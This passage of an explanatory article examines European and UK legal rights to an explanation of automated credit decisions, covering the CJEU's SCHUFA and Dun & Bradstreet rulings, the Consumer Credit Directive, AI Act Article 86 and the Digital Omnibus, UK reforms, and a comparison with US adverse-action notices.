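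The judgment sets no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on the score. If one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain level and another refuses 60, the ruling covers the first bank's use of the score. It is less clear whether it covers the second's, because other information evidently matters to that bank. The same score could therefore count as a decision when one bank uses it but not when the other does.

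Where the ruling applies, the agency needs one of the three exceptions to produce scores lawfully. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their production. The agency must also explain the score to anyone who asks, but it can explain only its own part, because the lender sets the cut-off and may have other rules that the agency doesn't know about.

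### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second case, C-203/22, settled what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing insufficient in an automated assessment. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, her credit score was good. In a final decision, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least not adequately explaining why it couldn't.

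CK then tried to enforce that decision, and the Vienna court handling the case had to work out what the company owed her. As CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes, the court thought she should receive at least:

- the personal data the company had processed
- the formula behind the score
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (all incomes from €20,000 to €30,000, for example)
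- other people's scores under the same rule, for six months before and after hers

The last item would have let her check whether the company had treated similar people alike. Before deciding, the Vienna court asked the CJEU how far the right extended.

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough to show the person which of their data it used, and how. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without an explanation they understand. The ruling largely ended the argument over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

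It is also why a formula is not enough. The printout of 500 tree branches described at the start was complete and accurate, but no applicant could use it to dispute a decision. The Court likewise rejected a detailed description of every step, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible as well as true.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents this as part of the duty, but the press release is worded less strongly, so a controller could probably comply in another way. A credit agency might also be unable to give a complete counterfactual explanation. It can calculate that CK's score would have been higher with one fewer unpaid bill, but whether she would then have got the phone contract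 depends on the operator's cut-off.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its logic was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Applicants must receive some information, but they have no guarantee of seeing the weights. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

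### What "actually applied" demands of a post-hoc explanation

The Court did not prescribe a method for producing explanations, but one that sounds reasonable but doesn't match the computation cannot describe a procedure "actually applied". The phrase is close to the US requirement that reasons describe the factors "actually considered or scored", except that the controller must also describe how it used the data.

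The lender using the invented credit model could write: "We used four entries in your credit file. Your missed payment and your many recent applications each raised your risk score. Your short credit history and high card balance raised it further, but only because you had both. You scored 9.5, and we refuse anyone above 6. With a low card balance, you would have scored 5.5 and we would have approved you." An applicant can follow this letter, and an auditor can check every sentence against the formula.

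No letter can describe a model of several hundred trees so completely, so the lender has to choose a post-hoc explanation, and the methods described earlier fit the phrase unequally well:

| Explanation | How well it describes what the lender applied |
|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley values | The values come from the lender's own model, but the reference profile may have played no part in the decision. The letter should state what the comparison is. |
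| LIME | The weights belong to a second formula that the lender never applied to anyone. |
| Counterfactual explanation | The lender can confirm it by running its model on the changed file, but it covers only one way to a different result. |
| A language model's guess from the file | The guess may name data that made no difference. |

A counterfactual explanation is therefore the easiest to defend as accurate, but it may not show the applicant how the lender used the rest of the data. Adding a list of the data used and the largest attributions would bring it closer to what the Court described.

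Decisions are harder to explain when lenders let a language model make them. A lender could truthfully write that the model processed the whole file and produced a refusal, but this would not tell the applicant how the model used any particular entry. The tests showed that the model's own explanation is weak evidence of that. The lender could change entries one at a time, rerun the model and report which changes reversed the refusal. It is uncertain whether this would be enough, because neither ruling concerned a language model. On a strict reading, a lender that cannot find out how its system used the data cannot give the explanation the law requires for a solely automated decision.

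### The new right in consumer credit law

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit law has included its own right to an explanation, in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225). According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), if a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention and for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also respond to the assessment and ask the lender to reconsider both the assessment and the decision.

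The legal scholar Łukasz Górski points out that this right is broader than the GDPR's in one important way, since the directive requires only that automated processing be involved. If a loan officer really did reconsider an applicant's file, the GDPR may not guarantee the applicant an explanation, but the applicant can still ask for one under the directive. The duty also falls on the lender, so the applicant does not have to show that an agency's score decided the outcome.

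The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had to adopt by 20 November 2025. If a country is late, an applicant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private lender. The wording quoted in SmarterArticles does not include "actually applied", but an account that misdescribes the assessment would hardly count as an explanation of it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

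The third right is in the EU's AI Act, which sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness among them. Under Article 86, someone can ask an organization that used such a system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it does not have to be solely automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it may add little for consumer loans.

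It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect in December 2026, even though its application date has passed. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. For systems on the Annex III list, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends nor expressly delays it.

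But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the delayed sections. The European Union also rewrote a transitional rule in Article 111. For a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every credit model now in use will have been in use before that date. Read literally, the rule would let a lender keep an existing model for years after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

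A court might, however, read the transitional rule narrowly, because the Omnibus preamble justifies the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards, and a lender does not need a technical standard to explain a refusal. Until a court does so, a refused applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR or the credit directive.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, reads the proposal as moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also change the test for when an automated decision is necessary for a contract, an obvious exception for a lender to rely on.

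These changes are not law. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating among the member states appeared to have dropped the redesign of Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore applies as it did when the CJEU decided the two cases.

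### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organizations may now make significant automated decisions that don't involve sensitive data, as long as they provide safeguards. A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, that a law authorizes it or that the applicant consented.

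Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling determined the result. The safeguards in Article 22C require the lender to give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The lender must provide this information without being asked, as in the United States, but the article does not specify that it must include the main reasons. To learn the logic behind a decision, the applicant still has to use the right of access in Article 15.

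British courts can take account of the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU. A British credit agency could therefore still argue that it only supplies a score and does not make a decision itself.

### Do these explanations help people contest decisions?

The CJEU assumes that people who understand a decision can challenge it, but several researchers doubt that current explanations make this possible. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, described by SmarterArticles, found that most research meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so. Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the popular methods cannot show that a particular refusal was wrong. SmarterArticles concludes that a company could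 send an explanation that is correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the recipient.

Other commentators expect more. CDBF says that telling people how changes in their data would affect the result is a good method. It cites Wachter and colleagues, who proposed these counterfactual explanations partly to help people contest decisions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* welcomes the Dun & Bradstreet ruling as a first step, since agencies had long refused to reveal how they weigh data, but notes that consumers still cannot demand the weights directly.

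Much of this disagreement depends on what the applicant wants to contest.

| Ground for the challenge | What an accurate explanation contributes |
|---|---|
| The file contains a mistake | It shows which entries the company used, so the applicant can check them |
| The company used data it was not allowed to use | It can reveal this, if the list of data is complete |
| The system never saw a relevant fact | It shows what is missing, so the applicant can tell a human reviewer |
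| The model misjudges people like the applicant | Very little, since showing this takes evidence about other borrowers or other models |

The first two grounds are part of the right's purpose, according to *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by Thomas Helbing, a German data protection lawyer. He writes that the explanation must let people verify that their data are accurate and that the company processed them lawfully. The critics' case is strongest on the last ground, because an applicant who believes the model is wrong about them gets almost nothing from an accurate description of how it works.

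The kind of explanation matters even when the problem is a mistake in the file. In the invented model, correcting a mistaken delinquency would not be enough for approval. If the explanation includes the effect of changing each entry, the applicant will know this in advance and can ask the reviewer to consider a lower card balance at the same time. The Court's suggestion about varying the data is therefore more useful to applicants than its optional wording implies.

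These are mostly arguments about what explanations could do. Comparing how often people get decisions overturned with and without explanations would provide better evidence.

### How these rights compare with the US notice

| | United States (ECOA) | GDPR | EU credit directive | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit, by a person or a machine | Solely automated decisions with a significant effect, in any field | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | Solely automated decisions with a significant effect, in any field |
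| Who acts first | The lender sends its reasons or tells the applicant how to get them | The applicant asks | The applicant asks | The organization gives information about the decision; the applicant asks for the logic |
| What the applicant learns | The principal reasons | Which data the controller used, and how | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic |
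| Human review | Not required | Required when the decision relies on a contract or consent | On request | On request |

Refused applicants in the United States often get a list of reasons without asking, whereas applicants in the EU who do not know they have a right to an explanation may never get one. The GDPR reduces this problem by requiring controllers to tell people about solely automated decisions when they collect the data, but an applicant may have forgotten the notice by the time of the refusal.

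Applicants in Europe who ask for an explanation should learn more than applicants in the United States. A list of factors is enough under US law but would not meet the CJEU's standard, because it does not describe how the lender used the data. But US law requires the lender to identify the factors that mattered most. A European controller could make them hard to find in a long, accurate account of its procedure, although the requirement that explanations be concise should limit this.

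Both systems require the explanation to be accurate, but neither makes the company test it before sending it. In the United States, bank examiners can compare letters with the model even if nobody has complained. European data protection authorities can also investigate, but in both of these cases the scrutiny began because one person pursued it. If a company claims a trade secret, the authority or court sees the protected information and can compare the explanation with it. A company that sends a plausible but inaccurate explanation and claims no secrecy may never face that check, because the applicant has no reason to doubt the letter. Applicants who do object may wait years. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU did not rule that SCHUFA's score could count as a decision until December 2023.
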